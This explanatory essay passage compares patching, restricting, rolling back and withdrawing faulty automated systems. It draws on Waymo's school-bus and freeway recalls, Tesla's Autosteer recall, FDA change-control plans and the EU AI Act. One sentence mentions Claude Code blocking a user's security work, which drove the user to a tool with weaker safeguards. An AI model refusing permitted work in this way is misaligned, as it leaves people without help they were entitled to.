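Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. They worry that companies will hesitate more once a model runs inside thousands of other products. Shutting it down would break those products, and some customers would switch permanently to a competitor. The company might also breach a contract guaranteeing a minimum level of service.

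An operator can have a financial reason to leave a faulty feature on and hope that a patch works, even when switching it off would be better overall. Suppose a feature earns its operator £100,000 a day and is worth another £300,000 a day to its users. A fault in it does £1 million of harm a day, mostly to other people, and the operator expects to pay £50,000 of that in compensation. Switching the feature off would prevent £1 million of harm a day at a cost of £400,000, but the operator would save only £50,000 and lose £100,000.

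Competition adds to this, because a cautious company loses customers to one that keeps running a similar model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool the losses, as shipowners do in mutual insurance clubs, so that a company forced to withdraw a model would recover part of the cost. They also advise writing exceptions into service contracts, so that a company isn't under pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

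Some of the reluctance is justified, because withdrawal can hurt users. A clinic that has built its appointment system on a model may have nobody left who can do the work by hand. Users may also switch to a product with weaker safeguards, as one engineer did after Claude Code blocked their security work.

### Waymo and the school buses

These choices are easiest to see with driverless cars, because American companies must report safety defects and their remedies to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. In a driverless car recall, the company files a description of the defect and often sends the cars new software instead of bringing them to a garage.

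In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a bad interaction between two pieces of software. A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and should move.

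Waymo found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Engineers validated the fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, followed on 10 December, when every car already had the new software. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo was more careful than most companies are when patching chatbots, since it knew the cause, tested the fix before release and rolled it out in stages.

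Waymo might also have gone back to the previous release. The fault had appeared only with the August software, so the earlier version was apparently free of it, though a rollback could have brought back other problems. Waymo's report doesn't mention the option. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggested that the cars may have been passing buses all along without anyone noticing. If so, a rollback would not have been enough.

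The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to restrict its service by keeping its cars off the roads while children travel to and from school. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported that the district said Waymo disagreed with its assessment of the risk and refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

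#### Did the update work?

Violations continued. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district counted 19 since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. The rollout had only begun on 5 November, so some of the cars in those five violations may have had the old software. But the count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

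One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children and asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident. The November update could have worked as intended and still not prevented the violation, because it didn't cover the worker's answer.

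The board later added a violation on 25 March to its inquiry, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which investigates whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo says its cars have had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not reached a finding.

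The fact that most of the incidents came after the update is weaker evidence against the update than it sounds, because the fault had existed for about two months before the fix, while NHTSA could count incidents for almost a year after it. If a fleet committed 12 violations in the two months before an update and 20 in the ten school months after it, most of the violations would come after the update, even though the rate had fallen from six a month to two. Outsiders can't make this comparison for Waymo without knowing the number of incidents and how many times its cars met a stopped bus. The public record does establish that the update didn't end the violations.

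Confirming such a fix takes time. According to the district's letter, violations averaged 1.5 a week. If the update had done nothing and violations still occurred independently at that rate, there would be about a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of a week without any and about a 5% chance of two such weeks in a row. By the rule of three, the district would need about 20 weeks without violations to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, to 0.15 a week or less.

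The restriction Austin asked for would have prevented violations during those weeks, but it would also have kept the cars from encountering buses and producing evidence. Waymo could have collected that evidence by putting trained drivers in some of the cars.

Keeping the cars off the road has a safety downside too. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. If people drove instead, there would be about 2.8 more crashes per million miles. But an average over all roads doesn't show how the cars behave around school buses. Koopman estimated, in what he called a back-of-the-envelope figure, that they broke the school bus law perhaps ten times as often as people did. Because a child could be killed, keeping the cars off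 the road for a few hours on school days seems a modest sacrifice.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo twice restricted its cars' freeway driving while it worked on fixes. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes.

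NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the restriction as an interim measure while engineers worked on the software. Waymo had also taken interim measures that spring, after cars drove into standing water. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps by 20 April, before it had a software remedy.

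Waymo began releasing the freeway update on 16 June. It improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a car that detected it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

The problem then recurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had released another update on 6 November to reduce entries into closed lanes, according to *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (AiSeek, 2026). It is unclear whether the three cars on 9 November had received it. On 10 November, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic.

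California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused freeway rides across the country (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) but continued on city streets. On 20 November it announced two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control, such as an officer's hand signals (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo had corrected one of the two faults with software by the time it filed, but Rivers found that it was still working on the other on 30 November. Waymo was handling the freeway fault by keeping its cars off freeways.

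Twice in 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and lifted the restriction, and each time its cars later entered closed lanes again. The restrictions worked while they were in force, because cars that stay off freeways can't enter closed freeway lanes. The weak point was the decision to lift them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing before a system returns to service, ideally with outside auditors. Waymo's recall report, as submitted on 2 July, gives dates for the update and the return to freeways but no test standard that the cars had to meet first.

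### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla patched Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot system that keeps a car in its lane, when it could have restricted where the feature worked. It recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on US roads, after NHTSA concluded that Autosteer did too little to make drivers pay attention. The over-the-air update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned Autosteer on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive. It didn't confine Autosteer to the divided highways that Tesla had designed it for.

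In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation, which had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. At the same time, it opened a recall query into the update. Cars with the new software had continued to crash, and NHTSA's own preliminary tests of the update had raised concerns. The agency later counted 20 crashes after the update. It also objected that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. A year later, the agency had still not reached a conclusion.

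Twenty crashes among two million cars don't alone show that the update failed, since some crashes would happen with any driver-assistance system. NHTSA's complaint about the design is stronger, because the update still relied on an inattentive driver to respond to a warning, much as a system prompt relies on a model to follow it. A limit on where Autosteer works would not depend on the driver's attention, but Tesla's maps would have to identify the right roads, and drivers would lose the feature on roads where many had used it safely.

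### How rules treat changes after approval

NHTSA doesn't approve software updates in advance, but the rules for medical devices are stricter. A company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell diagnostic software in the United States, and it normally has to submit a new application for a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

This fits badly with software that its maker retrains often, so in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, from December 2024, describes three parts:

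- a description of the changes that the maker intends to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another

The plan for a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow the maker to retrain it on images from a new kind of scanner. The maker could release the new version without another application if it still detects at least 90% of strokes in a test set that the engineers haven't used for training. The plan wouldn't cover the release of a version that detects only 88%, or any change that would let the program look for tumours.

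The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment of an AI system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

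Most of this does not yet apply. The Act originally applied the high-risk rules from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

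#### Chatbot patches outside both systems

Nearly all the chatbot patches described so far fall outside both the FDA's and the EU's rules on changes. The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for medical purposes, which usually excludes general chatbots, even if people ask them about their symptoms. General chatbots also aren't normally high-risk systems under the EU Act. OpenAI could therefore edit ChatGPT's system prompt to discourage flattery, and xAI could change Grok's image filters, without a new assessment under either set of rules. Neither set covers the shop's sentence about other customers' orders.

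The duties on general-purpose models concern a model's risks over its whole life and don't require each prompt edit to pass a test. A company that modifies someone else's model can take on some of those duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this depends mainly on how much computing power the modification uses, with a threshold of one third of the amount used in the original training, and editing a prompt involves no training.

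A patch can fall under the high-risk rules because of what the system is used for. If a recruiter uses a chatbot to rank applicants, an instruction to ignore gaps in employment could change who gets an interview. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider would have to consider whether that one-sentence instruction is a substantial modification.

### Can approval delay an urgent fix?

The obvious objection to requiring approval is that people continue to be hurt during the wait. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of device application within 90 days of review. If a fix would prevent 95 harmful incidents a day, a 90-day wait would allow 8,550 of them.

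Regulators have several ways to avoid this. Under FDA guidance, a software change that only restores a device to its approved specification usually doesn't need a new application. Makers of high-risk devices can strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the new wording. They must report most corrections that reduce a risk to health within ten working days of starting them, so the report needn't delay the fix. If a high-risk system breaks the rules, the EU Act will require its provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately. National authorities will also be able to let a system be used for a limited time before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life.

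A temporary restriction weakens the objection further. If the operator switches off the faulty feature on the first day, the 8,550 incidents don't happen, but users lose the feature during the delay. That loss is still serious if the feature detects strokes. A maker could prepare for such cases by including emergency changes in its plan, such as moving a threshold within a range that the FDA has already examined.

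Reviewing a patch after release avoids delaying it, but the review itself can be slow. Waymo needed no permission for its school bus update, and 18 days passed between the decision to release it and the last installation. NHTSA opened its query into whether the update had worked almost a year later. California acted within days of the freeway incidents in November because it issues the permits that driverless cars need and can restrict those permits. A regulator for chatbots would probably want operators to be free to patch at once, and would want the power to restrict a system itself if the patch fails.

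Follow-up reports also help. NHTSA told Waymo to file eight quarterly reports on its June freeway recall, then three annual ones. Most chatbot patches have no such requirement, so an operator can announce a fix without reporting on it again.

### Choosing between the four

How sure an operator has to be of a patch depends on what is at stake. Let H be the harm that the fault does each day if the patch fails completely, B the daily benefit of the feature, and q the chance that the patch fails. Restricting the feature is better when

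q × H > B

If the benefit is 20 and the possible harm is 100, the operator should restrict the feature unless the operator is at least 80% confident in the patch. If the possible harm is 10,000, the required confidence rises to 99.8%, which an afternoon of testing can't justify. The formula treats all harm as a single number, so it works best for losses that money can repair. An operator should demand more confidence before risking harm that can't be undone, such as a leaked address or a child's death.

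Being confident that a patch addresses the real cause of a failure matters as much as being confident that its code works. AECL fixed a switch on the Therac-25 that it suspected of causing overdoses, but patients continued to receive them. If engineers can't reproduce a serious failure, they can't properly test a patch for it, but they can often restrict the system's use in the conditions where the failure happens. Waymo did this in May, when it knew that its cars were entering closed freeway lanes but did not yet know why.

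A rollback is attractive when a failure began with a recent release, because the operator doesn't have to understand the cause. The operator still has to test the old version for the same failure, and OpenAI had no such test ready when it rolled back GPT-4o.

| Response | When it fits best | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and keep running | Mild or repairable harm, a known cause, and a patch that is easy to reverse | OpenAI's instruction about goblins |
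| Restrict | Serious harm that occurs in one feature, place or group of users, especially while the cause is uncertain | Waymo's pause on freeways |
| Roll back | A failure that began with a recent release, and an earlier version that passes a test for it | The GPT-4o update, in part |
| Withdraw | Severe harm that the operator can't confine, and no safe version to return to | The Therac-25 in 1987 |

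Operators can also combine these measures. At ten in the evening, the shop knows that its assistant is giving out addresses, possibly including the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. The leak comes from order lookup, which few customers need overnight, and last month's version probably has the same flaw. So the shop should switch off order lookup at once, write the missing check on customer numbers, and have someone try to bypass it before switching lookup back on. If the check isn't ready by morning, customers can still find their parcels on the ordinary order page.
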